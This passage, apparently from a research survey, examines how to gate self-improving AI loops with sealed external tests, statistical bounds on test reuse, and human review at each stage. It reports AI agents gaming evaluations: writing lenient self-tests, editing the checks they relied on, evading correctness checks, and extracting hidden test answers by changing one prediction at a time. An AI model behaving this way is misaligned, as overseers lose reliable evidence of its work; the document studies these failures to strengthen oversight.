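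A gate that misses some improvements may be acceptable if it still accepts the ones the developer needs. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work if there is a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Some operating systems already apply this idea to eBPF programs, small extensions that run in the system's core. A verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe, so programmers have to write them in a form it can check. An improvement loop could likewise restrict its proposer to changes that can be accompanied by a proof, such as faster versions of a routine.

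### Whether human judgement escapes the theorems

Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems cover only automatic gates, because a gate that consults a person is not a computable procedure in their sense. But Schmidhuber wrote that if there is no proof that a change is useful, humans "cannot do much either".

The exemption is correct, but it doesn't mean people are reliable, because the theorems don't establish how well a person would do.

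People can sometimes recognize an improvement that a sound gate rejects. An engineer who knows that the gate is sound can work out that it will reject q, and that q will therefore output 1 and is an improvement. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar program to argue that a system that is both accurate and trusted must fail to verify some programs that people can easily verify. But the engineer's advantage comes from reasoning about the gate from outside it, and a program can do that too. A second gate, built on the assumption that the first is sound, could also accept q, although it will misjudge other candidates.

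Much human review is also work that a computer could do. Suppose an engineer has 20 minutes to go through a checklist and must approve the change if every item passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes that a person can carry out a program's instructions without any insight. Conversely, according to Turing's thesis, a computer can carry out any such step-by-step method. If the checklist fully determines the verdict, the impossibility proof applies to it as much as to software. Because of the deadline, the engineer will also miss any problem that takes longer than 20 minutes to appear.

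*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of human involvement: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and extended interaction between a person and an AI system. It models the last two using an oracle, which in computing theory is an outside source that answers questions a program cannot settle itself. It models trivial monitoring as an ordinary function with no oracle, so a gate can include a person and still be subject to the theorems.

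Even a human reviewer whose judgement no program could match would still face a limit. Pérez-Acle reviews the classical proof that an oracle raises the limit by only one level. A gate with an oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, but it fails on programs that can consult the same oracle and do the opposite of what the gate predicts. A reviewer's advantage therefore depends on the proposer being unable to question or predict the reviewer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical study of how people could supervise powerful AI, assumes that AI systems can simulate human judgements very accurately. A proposer with that ability can in effect run the reviewer as a program, whether or not human thought in general is computable.

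A predictable reviewer can still help by bringing in information from outside the loop. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, consider two cases in which a system leaves exactly the same record but kept to its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one case. Adding more monitors of the same record does not help. Their example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so the only way to find out is to search the literature.

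The same argument applies to an engineer who reads only the bug-fixing agent's summary of a new harness, since a false summary can have the same wording as an honest one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models human judgement as one kind of external feedback, alongside search results and sensor observations. The exemption in Moser and colleagues' theorems therefore covers any gate that draws on new outside evidence, with or without a person, because such a gate is no longer a fixed function of the two programs' code. A proposer may learn to predict how the gate uses that evidence, and even which kinds of bug are common, but it does not control which bugs users will report next month.

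## Testing each change against a hidden external test

The simplest way to give an automatic gate new outside evidence is to add a test that the proposer can neither see nor change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied self-improvement with and without such a test. Language models wrote programs that play Atari video games, and each model could rewrite both its program and the program's tests.

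### When an agent writes its own tests

Each run started with a weak program and an initial set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In every round, the model read its code and the results of its own tests, then submitted a new program and new tests. The program's self-score, from 0 to 1, was usually the share of these tests it passed. The researchers also measured each program's true score by having it play games under conditions the model could not see, such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action. They never showed the model this score or used it in the loop.

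With no other check in place, seven models each produced a final program for each of five games. All 35 programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, yet 15 played worse than a program that presses buttons at random. GPT-5.5's programs had perfect self-scores in all five games, but its Seaquest program scored 0, while random play averages 68.

The figure of 15 slightly overstates the failure, because six of these were Pong programs that lost every game by the maximum of 21 points, only slightly worse than random play, which loses by 20.7 on average. Even so, a self-score near 1 was clearly very weak evidence of how well a program played.

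Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one but then overwrote it. In one run of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules for making self-written tests stricter. The first let the model strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and the second required each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, four of six models had a lower average true score under each rule than with no rule. Under the first rule, a model can add many harder tests of a situation that rarely comes up in real play. Under the second, a program can beat the trivial one while being much worse than the previous round's program. Neither rule compares the new program with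 the old one under conditions the model didn't choose.

Any gate is also limited by how much the evidence differs between harmless and damaging changes. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of all the evidence the gate receives when a change is harmless, and P₋ the distribution when the change does damage. The total variation distance, TV(P₊, P₋), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if the evidence always tells them apart.

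"The gate accepts" is one such event. If the gate accepts a share α of harmless changes and a share β of harmful ones, α − β can therefore be at most TV(P₊, P₋). Rearranging gives

(1 − α) + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

The left-hand side is the rate of false rejections plus the rate of false acceptances. Suppose 95% of harmless changes and 90% of harmful ones pass the agent's own tests, and the gate's decision depends only on whether a change passed. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates add up to at least 95%. Accepting every change that passes gives 5% false rejections and 90% false acceptances, while rejecting everything gives 100% and 0%. Changing the rule only trades one kind of error for the other. The agent's own tests can still be useful where they separate harmless changes from harmful ones, and an external test helps only if it separates them better.

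### How the sealed test works

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The model still writes and uses its own tests, but they no longer decide what the loop keeps. One round works as follows:

1. The model submits a candidate program and new tests.
2. The software that runs the loop checks that the candidate is valid and records its self-score.
3. The software plays both the candidate and the incumbent on a fixed set of hidden games and averages each program's scores. These games are separate from those the model practises on and those that measure the true score.
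4. The software accepts the candidate unless it is clearly worse than the incumbent.
5. After a rejection, the software restores the whole previous state, including the old tests.
6. The model learns only whether the software accepted or rejected the candidate.

If b is the incumbent's hidden score and c is the candidate's, the acceptance rule is

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

Here ρ is the tolerated loss as a fraction of the incumbent's score, and δ_min is a minimum tolerance for scores near zero. With ρ = 5% and δ_min = 0.5, an incumbent that scores 20 has a tolerance of 1 point, so a candidate passes with 19.2 but fails with 18.7. The tolerance keeps small random differences from blocking a candidate that is just as good. This gate is more lenient than the one in the bug-fixing example, which required a gain of at least δ.

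SEAL depends on four conditions, which apply equally to the bug-fixing loop:

| Condition | In the bug-fixing loop | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| External | The agent has no say in which bug reports and tests the gate uses | Choosing easy bugs |
| Sealed | The agent cannot read the reports, the tests or the scores | Writing repairs that work only for those bugs |
| One-bit feedback | The agent learns only whether its new harness passed | Using the score as a new target |
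| Rollback | The loop restores the old harness after a rejection | Measuring a loss but keeping it |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's check for false reports failed because the agents could edit what it relied on. Telling agents not to look at or change a test isn't enough. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) kept hidden data out of their agents' workspace, so the agents could reach it only through a program that returned the permitted feedback.

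### How much the hidden test helped

The table gives the average true score on Breakout over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Tests can only get stricter | Must beat a trivial program | Self-tests with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
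| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with SEAL than with no protection, most clearly Gemini-3-Flash, which went from 7.9 to 30.0. But the experiment did not keep the number of proposals equal between the two conditions, so extra attempts may explain part of the difference.

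They did equalise it in a smaller experiment with four models. The average true score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the loop used the model's own tests to accept or reject each change and restored the old version after a rejection, and 15.4 with SEAL. Self-tests with rollback achieved about 80% of SEAL's gain, and the hidden test added only 1.5 points. All three methods found programs of similar quality along the way, but the unprotected loop lost an average of 6.9 points from its best program to its last, compared with 0.5 for self-tests with rollback and 0.4 for SEAL.

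So most of the benefit came from the option to reject a change and keep the old version, even when the evidence was poor. This is probably because a badly broken program often fails its own tests too. The size of the remaining benefit is uncertain. With self-tests and rollback, GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 in the first experiment and 19.9 in the second. When results vary this much, measuring a difference of 1.5 points requires far more than four models.

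The evidence that revealing scores hurts performance is also mixed. Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7 when the model could see its hidden scores after a rejection, but its best and worst runs under SEAL were 52 points apart. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, since five of the six models did worse when they could see the scores and none did better.

On three other games, SEAL's final programs scored higher than unprotected ones in nine of 12 comparisons, the same in two and slightly lower in one. Guo and colleagues report no results for self-tests with rollback on these games, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the hidden test. Two models still lost every game of Pong by 21 points under SEAL, which can preserve a good strategy only if the model finds one.

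The hidden test can also accept a change that makes the program worse. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted two programs. The second raised the hidden score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the next 19 programs and kept the second one for the rest of the run. The hidden score is a proxy based on a limited number of games, and rollback to the previous version cannot undo a loss that the hidden test does not detect.

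### Small losses that add up

Even with perfect measurement, SEAL's rule could allow a large decline. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and each accepted version performs 5% worse than the one before. After 20 rounds, about 36% of the original performance (0.95²⁰) would remain. The gate can measure each of these losses, unlike drift beyond a time limit, but its rules allow them.

A similar decline can occur while the average rises. Suppose half the bug reports are for Python and half are for JavaScript, and each new harness raises the agent's repair rate by 7 percentage points on Python and lowers it by 5 points on JavaScript. The average rises by one point with each update. A gate that requires a higher average and allows a loss of up to 5 points in either language would accept ten such updates in a row, which together lower the JavaScript repair rate by 50 points.

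Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove that this can happen whenever a gate compares each category only with the incumbent. They propose comparing each category with the original version or with the best level reached so far. If the tolerance is η and each measurement is within ε of the true value, no category can fall more than η + 2ε below that reference, however many updates the gate accepts. With a tolerance of 5 points and a measurement error of up to 4, the limit is 13 points.

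In simulations where improving one category often harmed another, comparing each change with the incumbent let some category fall by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs, versus under 1% with either fixed reference. Hamm and Zhang also had a small language model rewrite its own instructions for six kinds of task. Without a check on each category, 13 of 30 runs had such a loss at some point, even though the average was higher than at the start. All 13 had recovered by the last version, so testing only that version would have missed the losses, but users who received every version would have been affected. None of the 30 runs that used the original or the best level as the reference had such a loss. Neither did any of the 15 that compared with the incumbent, probably because they accepted only about four changes each.

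This protection slows improvement. The average gain was 44 points when the loop kept any change that raised the average, 37 when it compared each category with the original, and 34 when it compared each category with the best level so far. The guarantee also covers only the categories that the test measures. If an update removes one of several safeguards against the same failure, the scores stay the same and the gate does not reject the update.

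### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

Each result returned from a hidden test reveals something about its answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this in machine-learning competitions. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits 200 sheets of random answers, keeps the roughly 100 that score above half, and makes a new sheet using their majority answer to each question. The new sheet will score about 60% on the hidden test. On new questions it would score 50%, because the contestant has learned only about those 1,000 questions.

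The attack needs only one bit per sheet, namely whether the score was above half. A proposer can do something similar unintentionally. If it builds on changes that passed and abandons those that failed, its later candidates gradually adapt to the particular items in the test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to limit the damage by counting what the proposer could have learned. Take a test of n randomly chosen items, each with a score from 0 to 1. For one candidate chosen without any knowledge of the test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average score on the test is more than ε away from the average over all tasks of that kind:

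P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With n = 1,000, this is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points.

Now suppose the proposer has received 20 accept-or-reject answers. Its next candidate can depend on the hidden items only through those answers, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of them. If everything else the proposer uses is unrelated to the test, each sequence leads to one particular candidate. In principle, someone could have listed all million candidates before choosing the items. The chance that the test misjudges at least one candidate on the list by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual chances:

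P(any error > ε) ≤ 2²⁰ × 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to 0.05 gives

ε = √((20 ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n) = √(17.55/2,000),

or about 9.4 points. To keep the bound at 4.3 points, the test would need about 4,800 items. With only 200 items, as in the bug-fixing example, the bound starts at 9.6 points and reaches 21 after 20 answers.

The same calculation shows why it matters how much each answer reveals. For 1,000 items that a candidate either passes or fails, the bounds are:

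| What the proposer has learned from the test | Possible histories | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 20 accept-or-reject answers | 2²⁰ | 9.4 points |
| 20 exact scores | 1,001²⁰ | 27 points |
| One candidate's result on every item | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 59 points |

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) found the same weakness in experiments. An attacker could exploit a reusable test that returned numerical scores, but rounding the scores, drawing fresh samples or releasing a result only once kept the attack within the paper's theoretical limit.

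### How fast tests wear out in practice

These bounds describe the worst case, and ordinary use often leads to much less overfitting (doing well on the test items but not on new ones). Blum and Hardt re-examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition and found little sign of it. Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, and the agents did at least as well with one-bit feedback as with full scores. In both studies, scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on untouched data. The researchers suggest that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the test items.

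By contrast, when the researchers gave the agents the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents did more than 10% better on that data than on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This was often because they had trained on the test items.

Reusing a small test also quickly inflates its scores, even without such encouragement. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whatever scored better on a reused test. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on untouched items. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The examples of failures given to the model proposing rewrites came from a separate set, so selection alone caused the inflation.

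If the proposer can study the test items, the score on those items can rise while performance on other examples falls. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports an experiment in which a loop used the same 20 examples to propose changes and to judge them. The score on those examples rose by 24 points. On a separate test, the gain peaked at 5 points after one round, and by round ten the system was 2 points worse than at the start.

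A hidden test becomes less reliable as it is reused, but requiring stronger evidence for later changes can compensate. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that limiting feedback is not enough, because the decisions to accept or reject changes also reveal information. Its method, REUSE, compares the candidate with the current version only on items where their results differ, and divides a fixed error allowance among all possible decision histories. Suppose the loop tests one candidate per round, the two versions differ on 30 items each time, and the overall error rate is 5%. To be accepted in the first round, a candidate has to do better than the current version on about 23 of the 30 items. In round 20, after three earlier acceptances, it has to do better on all 30.

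Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on loops that improved a machine-learning classifier over 200 rounds, with 2,000 reused items. In 30 runs, a simple rule that kept the best-scoring candidate accepted 75 false improvements, about 19% of all the changes it accepted. REUSE accepted no false improvements. But the final systems were almost equally good, gaining an average of 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE. Hu and Tang also found that the stricter acceptance rules they tested did not improve the results of whole runs.

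In these loops, later real improvements apparently made up for the false ones. A stricter gate is more valuable when developers release every version, when one bad change could do lasting harm, or when they need to know how much progress they have actually made.

### Replacing the test, and who should build it

Developers should decide in advance how many results they will take from a hidden test, and replace the test when they reach that limit. Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, has such a limit built in. It returns the score on the training data if it roughly matches the hidden test score. Otherwise, it returns the hidden test score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

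The limit is better based on acceptances than on the total number of answers. If a gate almost always rejects, the proposer learns little from another rejection. With 200 rounds and at most five acceptances, there are about 2.6 billion possible histories instead of 2²⁰⁰, and the error bound for 1,000 items is 11 points instead of 27. Hamm and Zhang therefore replace the test after a set number of acceptances. A lenient rule like SEAL's, which also accepts changes that make no difference, may reach that number sooner.

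New test items can be revealed after use, because Hamm and Zhang's guarantee requires only that the candidate is final before anyone draws the items used to test it. In the bug-fixing loop, the developer could freeze a candidate on Monday and test it on bug reports that arrive during the week. The agent can study those reports afterwards, as long as the developer tests the next candidate on new ones. The developer should also run the incumbent and the original version on each new set, because otherwise an easier set of bugs would look like progress.

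A smaller set of test items that the gate never uses can show how much the loop has gained. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 such items, which used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. With this check, the reported gain was no longer exaggerated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which they estimate would require a few hundred items.

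The proposer cannot build the hidden tests, and a copy of the same model is a poor substitute because it may have the same blind spots. A different model could draft items, but someone outside the loop has to check them, control access to them and decide when to retire them. People also have to choose what the items should represent.

Public benchmarks make weak hidden tests even if the loop has never used them. Bertran and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised test items during its original training, which would bypass every limit on feedback. Newly written items, or bugs that users have only just reported, avoid this problem. In a loop that also trains models, the records of hidden tests could reach the next proposer through its training data unless they are excluded.

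This takes continuing work. A loop that tests ten candidates a day would use up 20 answers in two days. If the developer then replaced a 1,000-item test, someone would have to supply an average of 500 new items a day.

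## Where people must check, stage by stage

A hidden test can show that a new harness repairs more bugs, but it can't show whether repairing those bugs is still useful. Every automatic check compares a candidate with an existing standard. People have to set that standard, notice when it is wrong and decide what to do with the results.

### What a person adds

A human reviewer who is worse than a program at finding errors may still understand the loop's purpose better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes of their survey do not show whether the criterion for improvement is still the right one. They also split the job of setting research directions into two problems, first choosing what deserves evaluation and then verification, and a better evaluator helps only with the second.

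People also know things that never enter the loop. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that only 5% to 20% of an organisation's knowledge exists in documents. A maintainer may know, for example, that an important customer relies on behaviour that looks like a bug. An agent could use this fact if someone wrote it down, so people's advantage shrinks as agents get access to more of a company's messages and records. Liu and colleagues propose recording such knowledge with the evidence for it, the cases it covers and who validated it, so that one person's check can serve many later decisions.

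A person can also take responsibility for a decision. A company can ask the engineer who approved a release to justify the decision, and can give the job to someone else if the answer is poor. It can replace a program too, but can't hold the program to account. This is a reason to have a named person make important decisions even where a program would decide equally well, although naming someone achieves little if they lack the time to look at the evidence or the power to refuse.

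These contributions matter at different points in the loop:

| Stage | What automatic checks catch | What a person must answer | What goes wrong if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and metric | An evaluator that crashes or scores the same candidate inconsistently | Does this score stand for something still worth having? | The loop gets better at the wrong thing |
| Data and training environments | Duplicates, broken tests, copies of known test items | Could a model score well here without the ability the designers want? | The model learns the shortcut |
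| Proposed change | Code that fails its tests, and many common bugs | Is the idea sound, and is the change worth keeping? | Weak experiments use up computing time, and code that works but is hard to maintain piles up |
| Experiment and result | Scores that do not repeat or that fall on a hidden test | Did the method cause the gain, and will it hold where it matters? | Later work builds on luck or cheating |
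| Promotion into training or release | A drop in any measured ability or safety score | Is the evidence good enough, given the harm a mistake could do? | One error reaches every user or the next model |
| After release | Crashes, slowdowns and rising error rates | Are people getting what the designers intended, and if not, how much should be undone? | Unmeasured harm continues, and later versions build on it |

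### The goal and the metric

Google DeepMind has put several results from its coding agent AlphaEvolve to practical use, which makes it a good case to follow through these stages. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that people define "What?" and the system figures out "How?". A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and writes an evaluation function that scores each solution. AlphaEvolve then gives Gemini models earlier programs and their scores, and the models propose edits. It runs the evaluation function on each edited program and stores the result for later rounds.

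Google used this method on four parts of its own computing system:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What had to stay the same | How people and programs checked the result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that ranks machines for each job in Google's data centres | Only machines able to run the job enter the ranking | Recent workloads not used in the search, then measurements in the data centres | 0.7% of the company's computing resources recovered |
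| How a kernel used in training Gemini splits up matrix multiplications | The multiplication itself | Input sizes not used in the search | Kernel 23% faster on average, Gemini training time 1% shorter |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | The circuit's function | Verification tests and review by chip designers | Unnecessary bits removed (no figure given) |
| Compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a way of computing a central operation in language models | The output for every input | Random inputs during the search, then review by experts | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster |

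Some of Sakana's kernels scored well by avoiding the correctness check. AlphaEvolve could not raise its score that way with the training kernel, because it could change only how the multiplication was split into blocks. Similarly, a bad ranking formula could waste data-centre capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. In the last two cases, engineers removed a way of cheating by limiting what the search could change (the second column of the table), so they did not need a test to detect it.

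Choosing a good metric takes longer than writing an evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Many details of an experiment become clear only once the first results arrive. For example, an engineer may not think to forbid something until a high-scoring program does it.

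Mathematics is easier in this respect. When the goal is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluation function only has to check the property and return the graph's size. Even there, the user typically provides the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). For the original AlphaEvolve paper, the mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open questions on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to express them.

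A goal can also stop being worth pursuing while every check continues to work. Suppose the company that runs the bug-fixing agent decides to retire the product the agent works on. The repair rate could keep rising for months on sealed tests made from that product's newest bug reports, with no cheating and no statistical error. The gate would be right to accept each change, yet almost nobody would benefit. The test results wouldn't reveal this, because the decision to retire the product was made in a planning meeting. An agent with access to the minutes might notice, but somebody still has to be responsible for asking whether the loop should continue.

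More often, a goal loses its value gradually. AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speed-up shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies that the kernel took up roughly a twentieth of the training time. Even if further search cut the kernel's running time to zero, it would save only about another 4%. The kernel's score would keep improving throughout, so someone has to judge whether the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

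### Data and training environments

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with automated safety researchers shows how hard it is to foresee every weakness in a set of tasks. Nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe preparing three sets of tasks for models: picking the better of two chat answers, marking answers to maths problems, and judging whether code was correct. They made sure a model could not solve the tasks from memory. They also balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, and collected the programs from several models so that one model's style would not give the answer away.

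The agents found shortcuts anyway, none of which the researchers had predicted. On the maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could mark answers without the weak supervisor. On the coding tasks, agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which models were more often correct. They also wrote and ran tests for the programs.

A hidden test doesn't necessarily catch such shortcuts. The researchers had set aside harder or different problems to see whether methods would work beyond the training tasks, but some of the shortcuts worked there too because the same patterns were present. Running a program is a good way to find out whether it is correct, and it counted as cheating only because the researchers were studying weak supervision, which is meant for cases where nobody can run a test. To see the problem, a reviewer had to know the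 purpose of the experiment and look at how each method earned its score. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to exploit, and used the other two to check whether the resulting methods worked elsewhere.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that the tests in coding benchmarks are sometimes too strict, because programmers originally wrote them to check one specific change rather than every correct solution. If a model trains on such tasks, it may learn to guess the expected implementation instead of solving the problem as described.

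Human screening can reduce the number of tests that reject valid repairs. People had screened SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench, for such tests. METR (2026) had maintainers review a small sample of AI-written repairs that failed the benchmark's tests, and found valid repairs for only one of 27 problems. The screening was not complete, since OpenAI found similar flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI adds that such flaws have recently become easier to detect as models improve.

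People also have to decide whose needs the data should represent. For the Gemini kernel, software collected the input sizes that people were using, then used half for the search and half for the evaluation. That made the test realistic for current users, but no automatic split could show whether next year's models would need the same sizes.

### The proposed change

A person needs to check a proposed change before the experiment, to see whether the idea is worth testing, and again before anyone adds the code to a shared project.

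The survey's finding that models overrate research proposals comes from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each proposal consisted of the hypothesis and planned experiments from a conference paper, without the results. The researchers classed proposals as sound or weak by the conference reviewers' scores, and left out papers with middling scores. The models then judged whether the experiments could test the hypothesis properly. A weak design might lack a fair comparison or measure something other than what the hypothesis is about.

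The table gives the percentage of proposals that models approved. The strict prompt told them to assume a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong.

| Model | Weak, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Weak, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 96.1 | 10.9 | 35.9 |
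| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The average model would do little to screen out unsound proposals with either prompt. If one proposal in ten were sound, then by the base-rate formula only 12% of the proposals approved with the standard prompt would be sound, and 17% with the strict prompt. The best prompt also depends on the model. The strict prompt made Claude Opus 4.6 a better judge overall but led GPT-5.4 to reject everything. A developer could discover this only by comparing each model's verdicts with judgements made independently of that model.

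The labels are imperfect, because the conference reviewers had read the full papers and may have reacted to flaws the proposals did not show. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved about 65% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some of the researchers' judgments may also be wrong. The models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones may do better.

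The consequences of a mistaken approval depend on the experiment. If an experiment takes a few minutes, running it may be easier than asking someone to judge it. Human review is more valuable before a training run that will occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

Once code is written, tests can show that it works, but maintainers may still have good reasons to reject it. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one, and they reviewed them as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automatic checks.

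Reviewers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency between reviewers. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. If an improvement loop accepted all of these changes, its test score would rise while the code became harder for people, and perhaps for later agents, to change safely.

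METR made a large allowance for inconsistency in the maintainers' reviews. It also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged after the same kind of review, and they accepted only 68%. A maintainer's verdict draws on knowledge that isn't built into the tests, but a single verdict is still a noisy measurement.

The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The changes were also small, with the human-written versions averaging about 17 lines. In an earlier METR study, its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, where the changes averaged over 500 lines. The newest model in the later study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date.

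Since then, developers have tried to put maintainers' standards into an automatic test. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark built with more than 20 maintainers, who specified the faults that would make them refuse a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, one such fault reduces a submission's score to zero. LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5.5 as having the highest score on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks in early October 2026, at 54.6. This is a weighted quality score, not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. Each task took about 40 hours of work to prepare. People can therefore do some of the judging in advance and reuse it many times, but they have to do it again for each new task.

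Models can also review code directly. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its codebase. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, all of which good engineers had missed. By that estimate, about two thirds of the bugs would still have got past both the engineers and the reviewer.

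Checking is easier if the proposed change comes in a form that people can understand. AlphaEvolve's formula for ranking machines in data centres is short. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c).

The formula is meant to avoid filling a machine's memory while its processors are still free, or the reverse, because the remaining capacity would then be useless. The sum c/m + m/c is smallest when c = m, so the formula favours machines where the job uses both resources at the same rate. A machine where the job would take 10% of each gets a priority of −2.2, while one where it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory gets −4.75. An engineer can follow this in a few minutes and look for cases where it would go wrong. Novikov and colleagues report that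 Google preferred this approach to reinforcement learning partly because the result was easier to interpret, predict and debug, though it also performed better.

### The experiment and its claimed result

In Anthropic's April experiment, the agents' headline score was 0.97, meaning they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The two human researchers scored 0.23, but the two searches were unequal. The people spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The agents worked for 800 hours in total over five days and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them use the test set to choose between methods. Some trained from many random starting points and built on whichever happened to score best. Some also learned the correct answer to a test item by changing their prediction for that item alone and checking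 whether the score rose.

Limiting the number of submissions did not help much, because the agents rationed their attempts more carefully and the same tricks appeared under any practical limit. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. It concludes that automated research needs evaluations the agents cannot tamper with and human inspection of both results and methods.

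For an improvement loop, it matters more whether a method works outside the experiment that produced it. The researchers tested the two best methods on maths and coding tasks that were not used in the search. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse, because it relied on the strong model's answers before training, which were poor for code.

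The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full report shows that it was a different one, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. The 0.97 method may therefore never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they adapted the method they tested badly, so the result does not prove that the idea is useless at that scale. Someone deciding what to build on would need these details, which the headline score does not include.

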